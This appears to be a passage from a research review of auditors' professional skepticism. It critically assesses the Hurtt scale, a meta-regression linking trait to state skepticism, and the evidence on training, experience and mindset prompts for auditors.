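A long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items have little to do with one another. With 30 items, an average correlation of just 0.16 between items yields an alpha of 0.85. Suppose the scale had five items for each of its six dimensions, and that items correlated at 0.6 within a dimension but not at all across dimensions. The scale would then measure six unrelated traits, and adding them into a total score would make little sense. Alpha would still be 0.73, which many researchers would accept.

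Even if all the items measured one thing, alpha could not show that it was skepticism. Consistent answers might reflect general self-confidence or a wish to look like a good auditor. Establishing validity requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, above all that scores predict how people examine accounts.

Factor analysis is a better check on the scale's structure. It identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and if Hurtt's model holds, there should be six groups that match her dimensions. Awadallah and Saadullah translated the scale into Arabic and tested it with 585 business students in Qatar, some of whom spoke Arabic, some English and some both. The scale worked better in Arabic than in English, but its items formed seven groups. Only three of these fitted Hurtt's dimensions well, and one of the three mixed items on self-confidence with items on suspension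 of judgment, so only search for knowledge and interpersonal understanding appeared as separate dimensions.

*Exploratory Factor Analysis on Hurtt's Professional Skepticism Scale*, a study in Malaysia, also found that suspension of judgment did not hold up as a dimension, although the other five did. This matters because suspension of judgment is the dimension closest to the rule that auditors must not settle for less than persuasive evidence. People may answer questions about it inconsistently because an auditor can delay a decision out of skepticism, such as when waiting for a bank's confirmation, or merely to avoid an argument.

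In a Turkish study, *Explanatory Factor Analysis on Hurtt’s Professional Scepticism Scale*, Karahan and Kaygusuzoğlu (2021) gave 23 of the items to 87 auditors, each from a different firm, and concluded that all six dimensions help to determine skepticism. However, they appear to have added up each dimension's items and analyzed the six totals instead of the individual items. Their preliminary statistical test has 15 degrees of freedom, the number for six variables, whereas 23 items would give 253. An analysis of totals can show whether the dimensions are related to one another, but not whether the items belong in the dimensions to which Hurtt assigned them.

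These results make comparisons between countries doubtful. Undergraduates in a Lithuanian study averaged 110.5, far below the usual figure, but they answered in Lithuanian, and the translated items may not have meant quite the same thing as the originals. A firm that set a single cut-off score for recruits worldwide could be selecting them partly by the language they took the test in.

Other researchers have compared Hurtt scores with other questionnaires. Khan and Harding (2020), in *Facilitating the application of auditors’ underlying skeptical disposition*, studied the personal values of 140 postgraduate auditing students. *Understanding Professional Skepticism Through an Ethics Lens* (2020) covers ethical sensitivity, ethical reasoning, concern for others and egocentrism among 119 first-year auditors. These studies help describe who scores high, but they provide little evidence about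 whether high scorers do better audits, since both measures come from questionnaires.

### Separating the trait from the state

A person with a skeptical disposition may still accept a weak explanation at the end of a long week. Robinson, Curtis and Robertson therefore set out to measure state skepticism with a separate questionnaire, using 126 audit seniors and 118 students. Researchers had usually inferred state skepticism from people's decisions, such as a higher assessment of fraud risk.

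Suppose an auditor scores high on the Hurtt scale but accepts a doubtful allowance for bad debts. She may never have doubted the allowance, in which case her disposition did not carry over to the task, or she may have doubted it but kept quiet because the budget had run out. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if they record only her decision, but they can if they also measure how skeptical she felt during the task. The distinction matters because the first case might call for a different way of looking at evidence, while the problem in the second might be how she is managed.

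The method is limited because people don't always know how carefully they examined something, and an auditor who has just been asked about skepticism may remember being more skeptical than they were. A state questionnaire is also no better than a trait questionnaire at showing whether the doubt was warranted.

### Whether high scorers behave more skeptically

Khan and Oczkowski's main contribution is a meta-regression, which combines results from many studies and tests whether features of the studies explain why the results differ. They collected 72 correlations between trait and state skepticism from 14 studies, after dropping a fifteenth study because its single correlation of 0.70 was an outlier. Fifty-five of the correlations were positive, and 24 of those were statistically significant. The other 17 were negative, and only one of those was significant.

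| Estimate of the trait–state correlation | Value |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.139 |
| Average weighted by precision | 0.106 |
| Weighted average, adjusted for imperfect trait measurement | 0.118 |
| After the main correction for publication bias | 0.031 |
| After an alternative correction for publication bias | 0.074 |

Even the weighted average correlation of 0.106 is small, meaning that trait skepticism accounts for about 1% of the variation in skeptical behavior. If both followed bell curves, an auditor in the top half on the trait would have about a 53% chance of being in the top half on behavior, so a firm that hired on the trait would do only slightly better than one that hired at random.

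The corrections address the possibility that journals and researchers favor significant results. A small study produces imprecise estimates, so its correlation has to be large to be significant. If only significant results get published, small studies will report larger correlations on average than big ones. Khan and Oczkowski tested for this pattern by fitting an equation in which the correlation depends on its standard error, a measure of imprecision:

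correlation = 0.031 + 1.136 × standard error

The equation predicts a correlation of 0.145 for a study with a standard error of 0.10, and 0.088 for one with a standard error of 0.05. For a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, it predicts 0.031, which does not differ significantly from zero. They therefore conclude that trait and state skepticism have no statistically significant or practically important association.

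That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The figures they report imply a range of roughly −0.06 to 0.12 around the corrected estimate, so a small positive correlation remains possible. More importantly, the evidence of publication bias disappeared once they accounted for differences in study design. They acknowledge that the apparent bias may only reflect those differences, but their discussion still treats it as established.

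The full equation with the design features also gives a correlation near zero, 0.025, but this figure applies to a supervised study of practicing auditors that measures skeptical action and whose article receives no citations, not to studies overall. With the average of about nine citations a year, the correlation is about 0.10, or about −0.04 if the study measures judgment instead of action. The underlying estimates are too uncertain to support strong conclusions from either number, but the result clearly depends on the type of study.

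### What the combined studies measured

The studies are a bigger problem than the statistics. Khan and Oczkowski classed every outcome as either a skeptical judgment or a skeptical action, but their own summary shows that the outcomes varied widely. Cohen and colleagues (2017) asked auditors how supported they felt by partners and their firm. In one study, Farag and Elias looked at students' personality traits and early identification with the profession, and in another, at how unethical students found certain ways of managing earnings. Ghani and colleagues (2019) measured ethical judgment. None of these outcomes is a decision about audit evidence. Knechel and colleagues (2018) included the incomes of Swedish lead auditors as well as their audit opinions.

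The Cohen study had the largest effect in the full equation, lowering correlations by about 0.16, and it may also have distorted the comparison between the two scales. Khan and Oczkowski report that studies using the inverted Rotter scale found correlations about 0.08 lower, which they take as further support for the Hurtt scale. But in the Cohen study, auditors who scored high on presumptive doubt felt less supported by partners, while those who scored high on the neutral measure felt more supported. Including those correlations would count against the Rotter scale, even though feeling supported has nothing to do with detecting misstatements. The distortion may be small, because Khan and Oczkowski checked whether particular studies changed the effect of other variables and found no important changes. Still, the Rotter effect was not significant under their strictest test, and Quadackers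 and colleagues, who used both scales on the same auditors and case, found higher correlations with the Rotter scale.

Khan and Oczkowski report that nine of the 14 studies were surveys, although they describe the literature as experimental. When a survey measures both the trait and the outcome by questionnaire, the two can correlate just because some people give more favorable answers throughout. That might explain why correlations were about 0.12 higher in unsupervised studies, which people completed by mail or online. Khan and Oczkowski suggest instead that unsupervised participants feel freer to answer honestly.

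The 14 studies are also fewer than half of the 32 that tested the link between trait and state skepticism, because the others did not report the kind of correlation that Khan and Oczkowski could use. Only about a quarter of the state measures came with a reliability estimate, so they could not adjust for measurement error. Such an adjustment would probably not change the result much. If the state measures had a reliability of 0.5, which is poor, and the trait measures 0.85, a correlation of 0.106 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.16.

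The evidence as a whole makes a strong link between Hurtt scores and expressed doubt unlikely. High scorers may still be better auditors, because expressing more doubt does not necessarily mean auditing better. In the example at the start of the report, the reviewer whose discrimination improved raised fewer flags in total because she objected to fewer sound balances. A trait that worked this way could be uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with the number of objections and still be one a firm should want.

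Khan and Oczkowski found that correlations were about 0.07 lower in low-risk settings, which fits this possibility. Apart from the effect of the Cohen study, this was the only result that passed their strictest significance test. They see the drop as a failing, because the standards expect auditors to be skeptical even without obvious warning signs. But when there is little sign of trouble, a good reviewer should raise few objections, whatever their disposition. To tell good judgment from complacency, a researcher would have to know which low-risk accounts were actually misstated.

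### Evidence that high scorers judge better

The most useful positive evidence concerns recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, studied it in 253 German auditors, most of them managers or seniors. When auditors received evidence piece by piece and revised their judgment after each item, those with higher trait skepticism showed less recency bias. In a more complex task, where auditors received all the evidence at once and made a single judgment, the more skeptical ones put in more mental effort, which reduced the bias.

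Experiments that vary the order of evidence avoid some of the trouble with counting objections. Suppose two groups see the same four facts about a company's inventory, two reassuring and two worrying, in opposite orders. Both groups have the same information, so they should reach the same assessment. If those who saw the worrying facts last rate the risk at 60 out of 100 and the others rate it at 40, the 20-point gap is an error caused by the order. Auditors who merely have a lower threshold for objecting would rate the risk higher in both orders, which would leave the gap unchanged.

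A smaller gap is therefore a sign of better reasoning, but not proof of it. An auditor who ignored all four facts would show no recency bias, and one who always rated the risk at 90 would be consistent but usually wrong. In a real audit, someone chooses the order in which evidence arrives. A controller who saves a plausible answer to a difficult question for last may benefit from an auditor's recency bias, so an auditor who resists that bias should be harder to mislead in this way.

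The effect was expected to come mainly from the dimensions that concern evidence rather than from the whole scale, which fits the results of the factor analyses. If curiosity and a questioning mind improve the use of evidence while self-confidence has a different effect, the total score will predict good judgment less well than some of the individual dimensions do. Researchers who report only the total could then miss the relationship.

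Knechel and colleagues also studied real audits, comparing the Hurtt scores of nearly 1,900 Swedish lead auditors with the opinions they issued. Outside the Big 4, auditors with higher scores were more likely to issue a report other than a clean one, but there was no such association inside the Big 4. They also found a positive association between skepticism and audit quality. Unlike a laboratory case, these audits involved real clients and real consequences, but a report that isn't clean shows only that the auditor objected. Unless one knows which clients deserved such a report, a higher number of them could mean better detection, a lower threshold for objecting or a riskier set of clients.

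More recent field research gives personality a larger role than the meta-regression does. *Using field based evidence to understand the antecedents to audit* (*Auditing*, volume 44) lists trait skepticism among the most important influences on skeptical action, along with the firm's general professional orientation and the individual's sense of accountability, motivation and intention to behave skeptically. So a skeptical disposition may matter in practice even if it predicts little in a half-hour exercise, perhaps because it has months to show during an audit. But a firm can change most of the other influences after it has hired someone.

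### Skepticism as a mindset and an attitude

Nolder and Kadous attribute the weak results to a poor choice of what to measure. A general questionnaire leaves out the context of the audit, and someone who is curious about everything may not be suspicious of a specific manager's estimate. Nolder and Kadous would measure the auditor's mindset and attitude in the context of the work instead of a fixed trait.

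The attitude is an evaluation, and in Nolder and Kadous's account it includes feelings about risk as well as beliefs. Two auditors might both put the chance that an allowance is too low at 10%, but only one might feel uneasy because the credit manager was evasive. A researcher who asks only for the probability will treat them as equally skeptical, although the uneasy auditor seems more likely to ask for another document. Attitudes also reflect social influences, such as what colleagues think of someone who keeps raising questions. Nolder and Kadous argue that including them improves predictions of how much evidence auditors will collect.

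A researcher could measure the skeptical mindset, meaning how the auditor works through the evidence, by recording which documents the auditor opens, which alternative explanations they consider and whether they look for evidence against management's explanation.

This division is more useful than a single score because the two parts may affect different errors. A more suspicious attitude will mostly make an auditor seek more evidence and object sooner, although the extra evidence may improve the decision. Working through the evidence better should help an auditor tell misstated figures from sound ones. Experiments that try to change auditors' mindsets test this idea more directly than questionnaires can.

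A measure closer to the task predicts better but explains less. Uneasiness about an estimate will naturally predict a request for more evidence about it, since the uneasiness comes only a step before the request. Such a measure also comes too late to help with hiring. Nolder and Kadous have a good reason to want the context in the measure, but if a state measure predicts additional testing, researchers still have to check whether the testing was worthwhile.

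The field study in *Auditing* also found that auditors' intentions to behave skeptically depended more on social norms than on their attitudes toward skeptical behavior or their confidence that they could carry it out. This suggests that an auditor with a middling score may ask more hard questions in an office where people expect them than a high scorer would in an office where nobody does.

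## Whether courses and score feedback raise skepticism

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, lists teaching among the things that encourage skepticism. It recommends case studies, training that spells out the behavior a good audit requires, practice in critical thinking and difficult conversations, and time for coaching. But the influence of education on skepticism is understudied and the results are inconclusive, according to a 2013 review by Hurtt and colleagues cited in *Does Accounting Education Affect Professional Skepticism and Audit Judgment?* (Fatmawati, Mustikarini and Fransiska, 2018).

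A course could teach auditors how fraud looks in the books, train them to think of several explanations before accepting one, or make them doubt people more in general. In the earlier example, the credit manager says the bad-debt allowance fell because customers are paying faster. An auditor who knows that staff can re-date old debts will look at the original invoices. An auditor trained to think of several explanations will ask what else could have lowered the allowance. An auditor who has only become more doubtful will believe the manager less. Knowledge and reasoning are more likely than extra doubt to help auditors tell true explanations from false ones.

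### Telling auditors their skepticism scores

In response to the PCAOB's concerns, some international firms had staff complete the Hurtt scale, which measures skepticism as a trait, then told them their scores and urged the low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz and colleagues tested the two parts of this practice separately in an experiment.

Participants answered the Hurtt questionnaire and, one week later, examined two simulated exceptions from the confirmation of accounts receivable. To confirm a receivable, an auditor writes to a customer and asks how much it owes. An exception is a reply that disagrees with the company's books. Many exceptions are innocent, as when the customer mailed a check on December 30 and the company received it on January 3. Others arise because the company invoiced goods it never sent. The auditor must work out which kind each exception is and how much more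 checking it needs.

The researchers varied whether participants received their score, a prompt to be more skeptical, both or neither. They measured how accurate the participants' skeptical judgments were and how much skeptical action they took.

| Comparison | Skeptical action | Accuracy of skeptical judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' full practice against the control group | More | Better |
| Separate effect of the score | More | No improvement |
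| Separate effect of the prompt | No change | Better |

The prompt improved accuracy, while the score added work, an effect that Saiewitz and colleagues describe as a loss of efficiency with no gain in effectiveness. A firm that tested only the prompt and score together would have concluded that the practice worked and kept both.

That result makes sense, because a personality score contains no information about a customer's reply. An auditor who learns that she scored low may want to look more diligent, and the easiest way to do that is to request another document. The extra work might still help in a real audit if it turned up new evidence, but it didn't improve judgments in the experiment.

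The effect of the prompt is harder to explain. Participants may have read the same evidence more carefully, which would improve their judgment without adding any procedures. But each participant judged only two exceptions, so the measure of accuracy is rough. A participant who objected to everything would get both right if both were misstatements, and one right if only one was. The level of action did not change, which is some evidence that participants were not objecting indiscriminately, because people who had only become more suspicious would probably have wanted more evidence too.

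The Hurtt score did not predict how skeptically people behaved in the task, which agrees with the weak correlations in the previous section. The firms may therefore have been giving people inaccurate feedback. Suppose half of a firm's 200 staff accept weak evidence too readily, and this is unrelated to their scores. If the firm prompts the 100 lowest scorers, it will reach 50 people who need the prompt and 50 who don't. It will miss the other 50 who need it, and they will have heard that they are already skeptical enough.

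On this evidence, the firms would do better to give everyone the prompt and withhold the scores. It is unclear whether the benefit would last through a two-month audit, since a prompt is closer to an instruction than to a course.

A course might also change the disposition itself, which researchers can test by giving students the questionnaire before and after. In *Developing Professional Scepticism*, Healy, Murphy and colleagues describe their earlier study of Irish students, whose skepticism levels were the same after an audit module as before it. They also found no evidence that an intervention designed to improve the students' audit-related judgment affected those levels.

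If the questionnaire measures a stable trait, unchanged scores are to be expected and don't mean that the teaching failed. Students could learn a good deal about evidence and still describe their personalities in the same way. A rise in scores would have been ambiguous too, since a course on auditing also teaches students how auditors are supposed to answer such questions. Comparing questionnaire scores from before and after a course is therefore a poor way to judge the course.

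### Courses about fraud

Most auditors have little or no direct experience of fraud, so a course may be the only place where they see what it looks like. Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011), in *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism*, studied students who took a university course in forensic accounting, the use of accounting to investigate fraud and disputes. They inferred from the students' risk assessments that the course had raised their skepticism. When they retested the trained students seven months after the course, the students' performance had held up.

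The researchers also asked a panel of experts to rate the relevance of various fraud-risk factors, which are circumstances that make fraud more likely, such as a bonus that depends on reported profit. Untrained students rated the factors significantly less relevant than the experts did, while students who had taken the course generally rated them more relevant than the experts did.

The course therefore seems to have made students more suspicious than the experts. Suppose the experts gave a factor 60 points out of 100, untrained students gave it 45 and trained students gave it 70. The trained students' score would be closer to the experts' score than the untrained students' score was, but it would be too high instead of too low.

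The experts may have been wrong. Mark Peecher observed that experienced auditors can become too relaxed about fraud, in which case the trained students might be more accurate than the panel. Agreement with experts is therefore only a proxy for accuracy. A more direct test would have students assess two companies, one with fraud in its accounts and one without, and check whether the course widened the gap between the two risk ratings.

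The seven-month result is good news if students learned to recognize fraud, because the knowledge could last until their first job. If they instead learned to rate everything as riskier, they will take that habit into their first audits, where most of what they examine will be sound.

*Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?* (Lloyd Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau, 2012) appears to offer much better evidence, since it tested working professionals and had a proper comparison group. During a 64-hour training program, 143 experienced auditors spent 30 minutes on fraud risk, while another 226 spent the same time on general internal control risk. All 369 completed a complex audit simulation containing 15 planted red flags. Those who had the fraud session identified significantly more of the flags and gained more knowledge about fraud risk. The researchers concluded that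 even modest exposure to fraud training is quite effective.

Even taken at face value, the finding concerns only hits. If the simulation had contained 45 harmless details alongside its 15 red flags, an untrained auditor might have marked 6 red flags and 6 harmless details, and a trained auditor 9 red flags and 12 harmless details. The trained auditor would have found 50% more red flags, but with almost the same d′ (0.88 compared with 0.86). Half an hour on fraud could easily have this effect just by telling auditors that the day is about fraud.

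The data are also in serious doubt. The second author, James Hunton, was a professor at Bentley University. *Statement from Provost Michael J. Page* reports that an internal investigation found that Hunton, acting alone, had falsified data in two papers. It adds that Bentley and the publishers would review the rest of his work there.

Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, later counted 37 retractions of Hunton's papers. One publisher withdrew work that nobody had specifically shown to be false. According to the retraction notice, Hunton had collected the data himself and his co-author had no chance to deal with the participants, so no one could independently vouch for the data. The notice quotes the Bentley ethics officer's conclusion that all of Hunton's research at the university "must now be considered suspect".

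The fraud-training study came out in May 2012, seven months before Hunton resigned from Bentley. The publisher's page shows no retraction notice, and the findings against Hunton don't prove that this study's data are false. But all his work at Bentley is under suspicion. Unless someone can show independently where the 369 auditors' responses came from, the study should not count as evidence that fraud training works.

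*Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments* (Enget, 2015) is a much smaller study with a more useful design. It used two versions of a company case, one with a financial statement fraud and one without. Forty auditors and ten forensic professionals assessed the risk of fraud and changed the audit plan in response, and Enget compared their answers with those of a benchmark panel. She recorded the fraud-related courses, training, certifications and experience that participants already had, but did not train them herself.

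Participants with fraud certifications did well at assessing the risk but not at changing the audit plan. On average they over-audited, meaning they planned more work than was needed. Participants who had worked on fraud-related tasks changed the plan more effectively.

The difference is plausible because an auditor can recognize that revenue looks suspicious without knowing which test would expose the scheme. If a company has invented some of its customers, an auditor can recalculate twice as many invoices and find no errors. Checking that the customers exist would take less time and reveal more. A course that teaches warning signs but not which procedures to use in response may well produce auditors who worry for good reason but spend the extra hours on the wrong tests.

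Enget also found that participants were more likely to under-audit when the case contained no fraud. By the panel's standard, doing very little was a mistake even in those cases. An auditor doesn't know in advance that a company is honest and has to do enough work to justify that conclusion.

These results are tentative because they come from only 50 participants and compare five kinds of training and experience. They also don't establish that certification causes over-auditing, since people who seek a certificate in fraud examination may already be unusually suspicious before they enroll.

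### Practice in explaining odd figures

Training in reasoning doesn't have to mention fraud. *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* (Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman, 2015) covers a task that firms increasingly give to junior staff. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares a company's figures with expectations based on past years, related figures or the industry, and looks for an explanation when they don't match. Junior auditors do this less well than managers and partners.

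Researchers taught junior auditors to first generate possible explanations (divergent thinking), then evaluate them and eliminate those that don't work (convergent thinking). One group learned both stages, another learned only the first, and a control group learned neither.

Strategic Finance's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* describes the method in more detail. The auditor first asks a broad question about what is surprising in the figures and answers it in a complete sentence that describes the odd information. She then sets herself the challenge of finding plausible reasons for it. She rejects nothing at this stage, because if she judges too early, she is likely to settle on whatever came to mind first.

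She then asks two screening questions about each explanation. The first is whether it leaves anything unusual unexplained. Suppose customers are more satisfied than last quarter, but revenue and units sold have both fallen. A price cut could account for the happier customers and the lower revenue, but not for the drop in units. The second is whether the explanation implies changes that didn't happen. Looser credit terms would explain a rise in bad debts, but they should also increase sales. If sales are flat, the auditor should doubt that explanation. She has to change or drop any explanation that fails either test.

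Auditors trained only in divergent thinking produced more and better explanations than the control group. Those trained in both stages improved further and were more likely both to think of the correct explanation and to choose it.

Some invented numbers show why the second stage could matter so much. The chance of finishing with the right explanation is the chance that it is on the auditor's list (g) multiplied by the chance that she picks it from the list (c):

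P(right) = g × c

Suppose an untrained auditor thinks of the right explanation 40% of the time and, when she does, picks it half the time. She is then right in 20% of cases. Training in divergent thinking might raise the first rate to 60%, but a longer list is harder to choose from, so the second rate might fall to 35%, and she would be right 21% of the time. Training in both generating explanations and choosing among them might raise the rates to 65% and 60%, and she would be right 39% of the time.

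This is the best outcome measure in the research on training because each case has a correct answer that an auditor can't reach by objecting more. Someone who suspects fraud behind every odd figure will be wrong whenever the cause is innocent. The experiment also suggests a problem with telling auditors to question everything. That advice covers only the first stage, so it may leave auditors with many doubts and no good way to resolve them.

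The method is fairly quick to teach. Strategic Finance estimates that a basic session would take about two hours, or about four with practice and feedback. But auditors can use the method only after they notice an odd figure to explain, such as a rise in bad debts.

It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to other tasks. In *Do Higher-Ranking Auditors Behave More Skeptically?*, Grohnert, Meuwissen and colleagues accept that training prepares auditors well for structured tasks that a firm can anticipate, even complex ones, and cite the Plumlee study as an example. But they argue that audit tasks vary and change too much for courses to cover, so auditors have to learn much of what they know on the job. A general way of testing explanations should transfer to new tasks better than a list of known fraud schemes. Researchers could check this by training auditors on analytical procedures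 and testing them months later on something else, such as a contract or a valuation.

### Whether education and experience make auditors more skeptical

Training studies are scarce, so researchers often compare people who have more education or experience with people who have less. The larger such study, by Fatmawati and colleagues, covered 227 final-year accounting students in Indonesia. Some were undergraduates, and the others were graduates in a professional program for future registered accountants, which includes an internship. The professional students scored higher on the Hurtt scale. The researchers concluded that more formal education goes with higher trait skepticism, and they present education as a way to improve the trait.

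Selection could produce the same gap. Only some undergraduates go on to the professional program, and they are presumably the ones who like accounting or think they are good at it. Suppose undergraduates average 132 on the Hurtt scale, with the half who will continue averaging 136 and the rest 128. The professional students will score four points higher than the undergraduates even if the program has no effect on their skepticism. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the same people when they enter the program and when they leave.

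Fatmawati and colleagues also ran an experiment on how students judge the risk of fraud or error. They varied whether the students' previous experience with a client was positive, negative or neutral. The students' judgments depended mainly on that experience rather than on trait skepticism, especially among the less skeptical students. The researchers consider it a strength that the more skeptical students were less swayed. That may be right, since good experience with a client can lead an auditor to miss fraud. But trouble in earlier audits is also evidence, and an auditor who ignores it will underestimate the client's risk.

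Healy and colleagues made a similar comparison in Ireland between 66 master's students with very little work experience and 31 accountancy trainees with an average of seven years' experience. The trainees scored significantly higher overall and on autonomy, reflection and critical reflection. Differences on the other four dimensions, including the search for knowledge, were not significant. The researchers conclude that skepticism grows with experience.

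In their results, experience in auditing and experience in other jobs had the same effect on the scores, which makes it doubtful that audit work is responsible. If trainees learned skepticism by examining evidence, those who had spent their years in auditing should have learned more of it. Perhaps people become more independent as they get older, or more willing to describe themselves that way. Selection also matters, because people who disliked the work or kept failing its exams would have dropped out before seven years had passed. The pattern isn't consistent across countries either, since Robinson, Curtis and Robertson found that American students scored higher than working audit seniors.

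Studies of real audits are more informative about accuracy, and Fatmawati and colleagues summarize several. Gul and colleagues (2013) found that auditors with a master's degree were less likely than others to issue a modified opinion, meaning a report that isn't clean. Li and colleagues (2016) found that they were also less likely to perform failed audits. If both findings hold for the same kind of auditor, better-educated auditors object less often and also miss less, which would suggest they are better at telling sound accounts from flawed ones. But they may just have healthier clients, which deserve clean reports and whose audits are rarely judged failures.

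The clearest sign that experience helps auditors tell when fraud is present comes from a 2001 experiment by Knapp and Knapp, described by Enget. Auditors of different ranks used analytical procedures to judge the risk of fraud. Managers were more likely than senior associates to rate the risk higher when fraud was present and lower when it was absent. A general shift toward more or less suspicion would have moved both ratings in the same direction. Selection could still account for some of the difference, because firms promote people whose judgment they trust.

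This result may also help explain a long-running disagreement over whether experienced auditors are more skeptical than junior ones. Grohnert and colleagues list studies that found they were more skeptical and others that found they were less so. If managers doubt bad accounts more and good accounts less, a study's result will depend on the case the researcher wrote. Experienced auditors will look skeptical when the case has strong signs of trouble and complacent when the signs are weak.

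Grohnert and colleagues' own study, however, gives less reason to trust experience. They had 166 auditors, ranging from associates to partners, work on an accounts receivable task in a computer program that recorded which information they opened. The associates' searches were the most extensive and the most closely targeted, and their judgments were the most accurate. Managers and partners were no more accurate than the seniors below them. Associates may have had an advantage because they routinely work on receivables, while partners mostly review that work. The paper is also a draft that its authors were substantially rewriting, so the results may change.

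The same auditors rated how strongly their firm had a learning culture, in which people can admit mistakes, ask why and challenge one another's judgments. Among managers and partners, those who rated their firm higher searched more skeptically and were more inclined to act on what they found. Years of work may teach an auditor little if nobody discusses what went wrong. But the auditors were rating their own firms, and managers who ask hard questions may also be more likely to find colleagues willing to discuss them.

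Healy and colleagues suggest combining both approaches by giving trainees realistic exercises, some in virtual reality, along with time to reflect and guidance from experienced staff. Their survey didn't test any of this. A firm that tries it could include some exercises in which the accounts are sound, and record how often trainees object to those accounts before and after the program.

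## Whether instructions and mindset prompts raise skepticism

An instruction takes seconds to give and requires no training course. The prompt that some audit firms sent with skepticism scores made judgments more accurate, even though it contained no information about how fraud works. Researchers have tried many other prompts, including remarks from a partner and changes to the forms that auditors fill in.

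A prompt can change state skepticism because a person's disposition doesn't fully determine how they approach a particular task. An auditor with a middling Hurtt score might read a contract to check that the totals add up, or to look for things the controller doesn't want to discuss. An instruction that morning could determine which she does without changing her answers to the questionnaire. Nolder and Kadous call the way a person approaches a task a mindset, and they note that people can switch between mindsets fairly easily. A mindset also tends to carry over to the next task until something about that task displaces it.

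That could happen often in audit work. Fehrenbacher, Triki and Weisner, in *Can Multitasking Influence Professional Skepticism?*, cite earlier research in which auditors dealt with a single client in only 25% of their work sessions. An auditor who leaves a planning meeting skeptical may lose that mindset the same afternoon while rushing to finish another client's file. The experiments described below measured skepticism in the same session as the prompt, so they show the prompt's short-term effects but not whether those effects last through an audit.

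### Deliberative and abstract thinking

Most of the prompts draw on one of two distinctions from psychology. Suppose a company paid $50 million for a smaller business and now has to show that the business is still worth that much. Its managers forecast that sales will grow 8% a year.

People in a deliberative mindset are still deciding whether to do something and are open to reasons on both sides, while people in an implemental mindset have decided and are working out how to do it. An auditor in a deliberative mindset asks whether 8% is reasonable and what would count against it. In an implemental mindset, she treats 8% as the figure she has to document and plans which schedules she needs to finish the file.

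Abstract and concrete thinking differ in their level of detail. Suppose managers forecast that sales will grow 8%. An auditor thinking abstractly asks why sales should grow at all, and considers the forecast alongside facts from other parts of the audit, such as a factory closure or the loss of a big customer. An auditor thinking concretely asks how the managers arrived at 8% and checks each contract and price increase behind it.

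The two distinctions overlap, since someone who is still deciding will often look at the wider picture. But an auditor can deliberate over one clause of a contract, or make a general plan for carrying out a decision. Fehrenbacher and colleagues warn against treating the distinctions as equivalent. The labels are easy to mix up, as Jason Rasso's work on documentation instructions shows. In his 2013 dissertation, *Psychological Distance*, Rasso described the instructions as inducing deliberative or implemental mindsets. In his 2015 paper, *Construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates*, he described instructions that promote broad, abstract interpretations of evidence.

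### Experiments on complex estimates

Auditors have particular trouble with estimates like the 8% forecast, because the evidence against them is often scattered through the file. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) analyzed auditors' errors and concluded that auditors need to think more broadly and use information from more sources. In their experiment, inducing a deliberative mindset made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. These auditors noticed more of the contradictory information from different parts of the audit and used it in their analysis. Further tests indicated that they were thinking differently rather than just working harder.

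Auditors who catch more unreasonable estimates have a higher hit rate, but they may also reject more reasonable ones. Suppose a prompt raises the share of auditors who reject an unreasonable estimate from 40% to 60%. If the share who reject a reasonable estimate stays at 20%, d′ rises from 0.59 to 1.09. If that share rises to 37%, d′ stays at 0.59 and the prompt has only lowered the threshold for rejecting an estimate. Griffith and colleagues' auditors used contradictory facts to reach their judgments, which makes a rise in d′ more likely, because there should be fewer such facts to find when an estimate is reasonable. Auditors who had merely become more suspicious could have rejected the estimate without noticing those facts.

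*A study of auditors professional skepticism* supports this interpretation, although its author claimed only some support for the main theme. Auditors with a deliberative mindset were more likely to correctly answer questions about details mentioned in passing in a fair value case. (Fair value is roughly the price an asset would fetch in a sale today.) Suspicion alone does not help with such questions, because they have right answers.

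In Rasso's dissertation experiment, experienced auditors played the role of an audit senior evaluating a client's fair value estimate. One group documented the evidence under instructions designed to keep them in a deliberative mindset, a second did so under implemental instructions, and a third documented nothing. The deliberative group scored higher than both other groups on several measures of skepticism. Because it also outscored the group that documented nothing, the gap cannot be due only to the implemental instructions making auditors less skeptical. Writing up the evidence cannot explain the result either, since the first two groups both did so.

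The experiment varied only the instructions, and all the auditors evaluated the same client's estimate, so it cannot show whether those given deliberative instructions would also have doubted a better estimate. In the 2015 article, Rasso reports that auditors thought and acted more skeptically under instructions that promoted abstract interpretations. *Discussion of construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates* (Frank and Hoffman, 2015), a commentary on the article, relays comments from a conference on auditing estimates. Fehrenbacher and colleagues cite the commentary when they mention the risk that such instructions make auditors process information in an unfamiliar way.

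A prompt that improves judgment may also hinder action. The dissertation *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks* manipulated participants' mindsets and measured their skeptical judgment and skeptical action on an audit task. As the theory predicted, a deliberative mindset helped with judgment, and an implemental mindset, which focuses on planning how to act, helped with action. An auditor who is still weighing both sides may recognize that a figure of 8% looks high and yet put off telling the partner. A firm might therefore want to prompt auditors to deliberate first and, once they reach a conclusion, prompt them to plan what to do about it.

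Careful thought does not always lead to more doubt. IFAC's *Research insights auditor professional skepticism part II*, a research review, describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2015) in which auditors who thought intuitively were more skeptical than those who thought analytically. If skepticism means doubt, this fits the results on deliberation. An auditor may feel uneasy about a manager's answer and then reason her way to accepting it. Whether she was right depends on whether the manager was telling the truth.

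### When one task affects the next

Fehrenbacher and colleagues had auditors complete one task and then an unrelated task for a different client, without telling them how to think. They tested whether the first task affected the second.

In the first task, auditors read 40 statements about a company, 28 of which indicated a risk of fraud. One group sorted the statements into three broad categories: pressures to commit fraud, opportunities for it, and attitudes that might excuse it. The other group received the statements already sorted and rated how much each one raised or lowered the risk. The researchers expected sorting to induce abstract thinking, and rating to induce or at least sustain concrete thinking.

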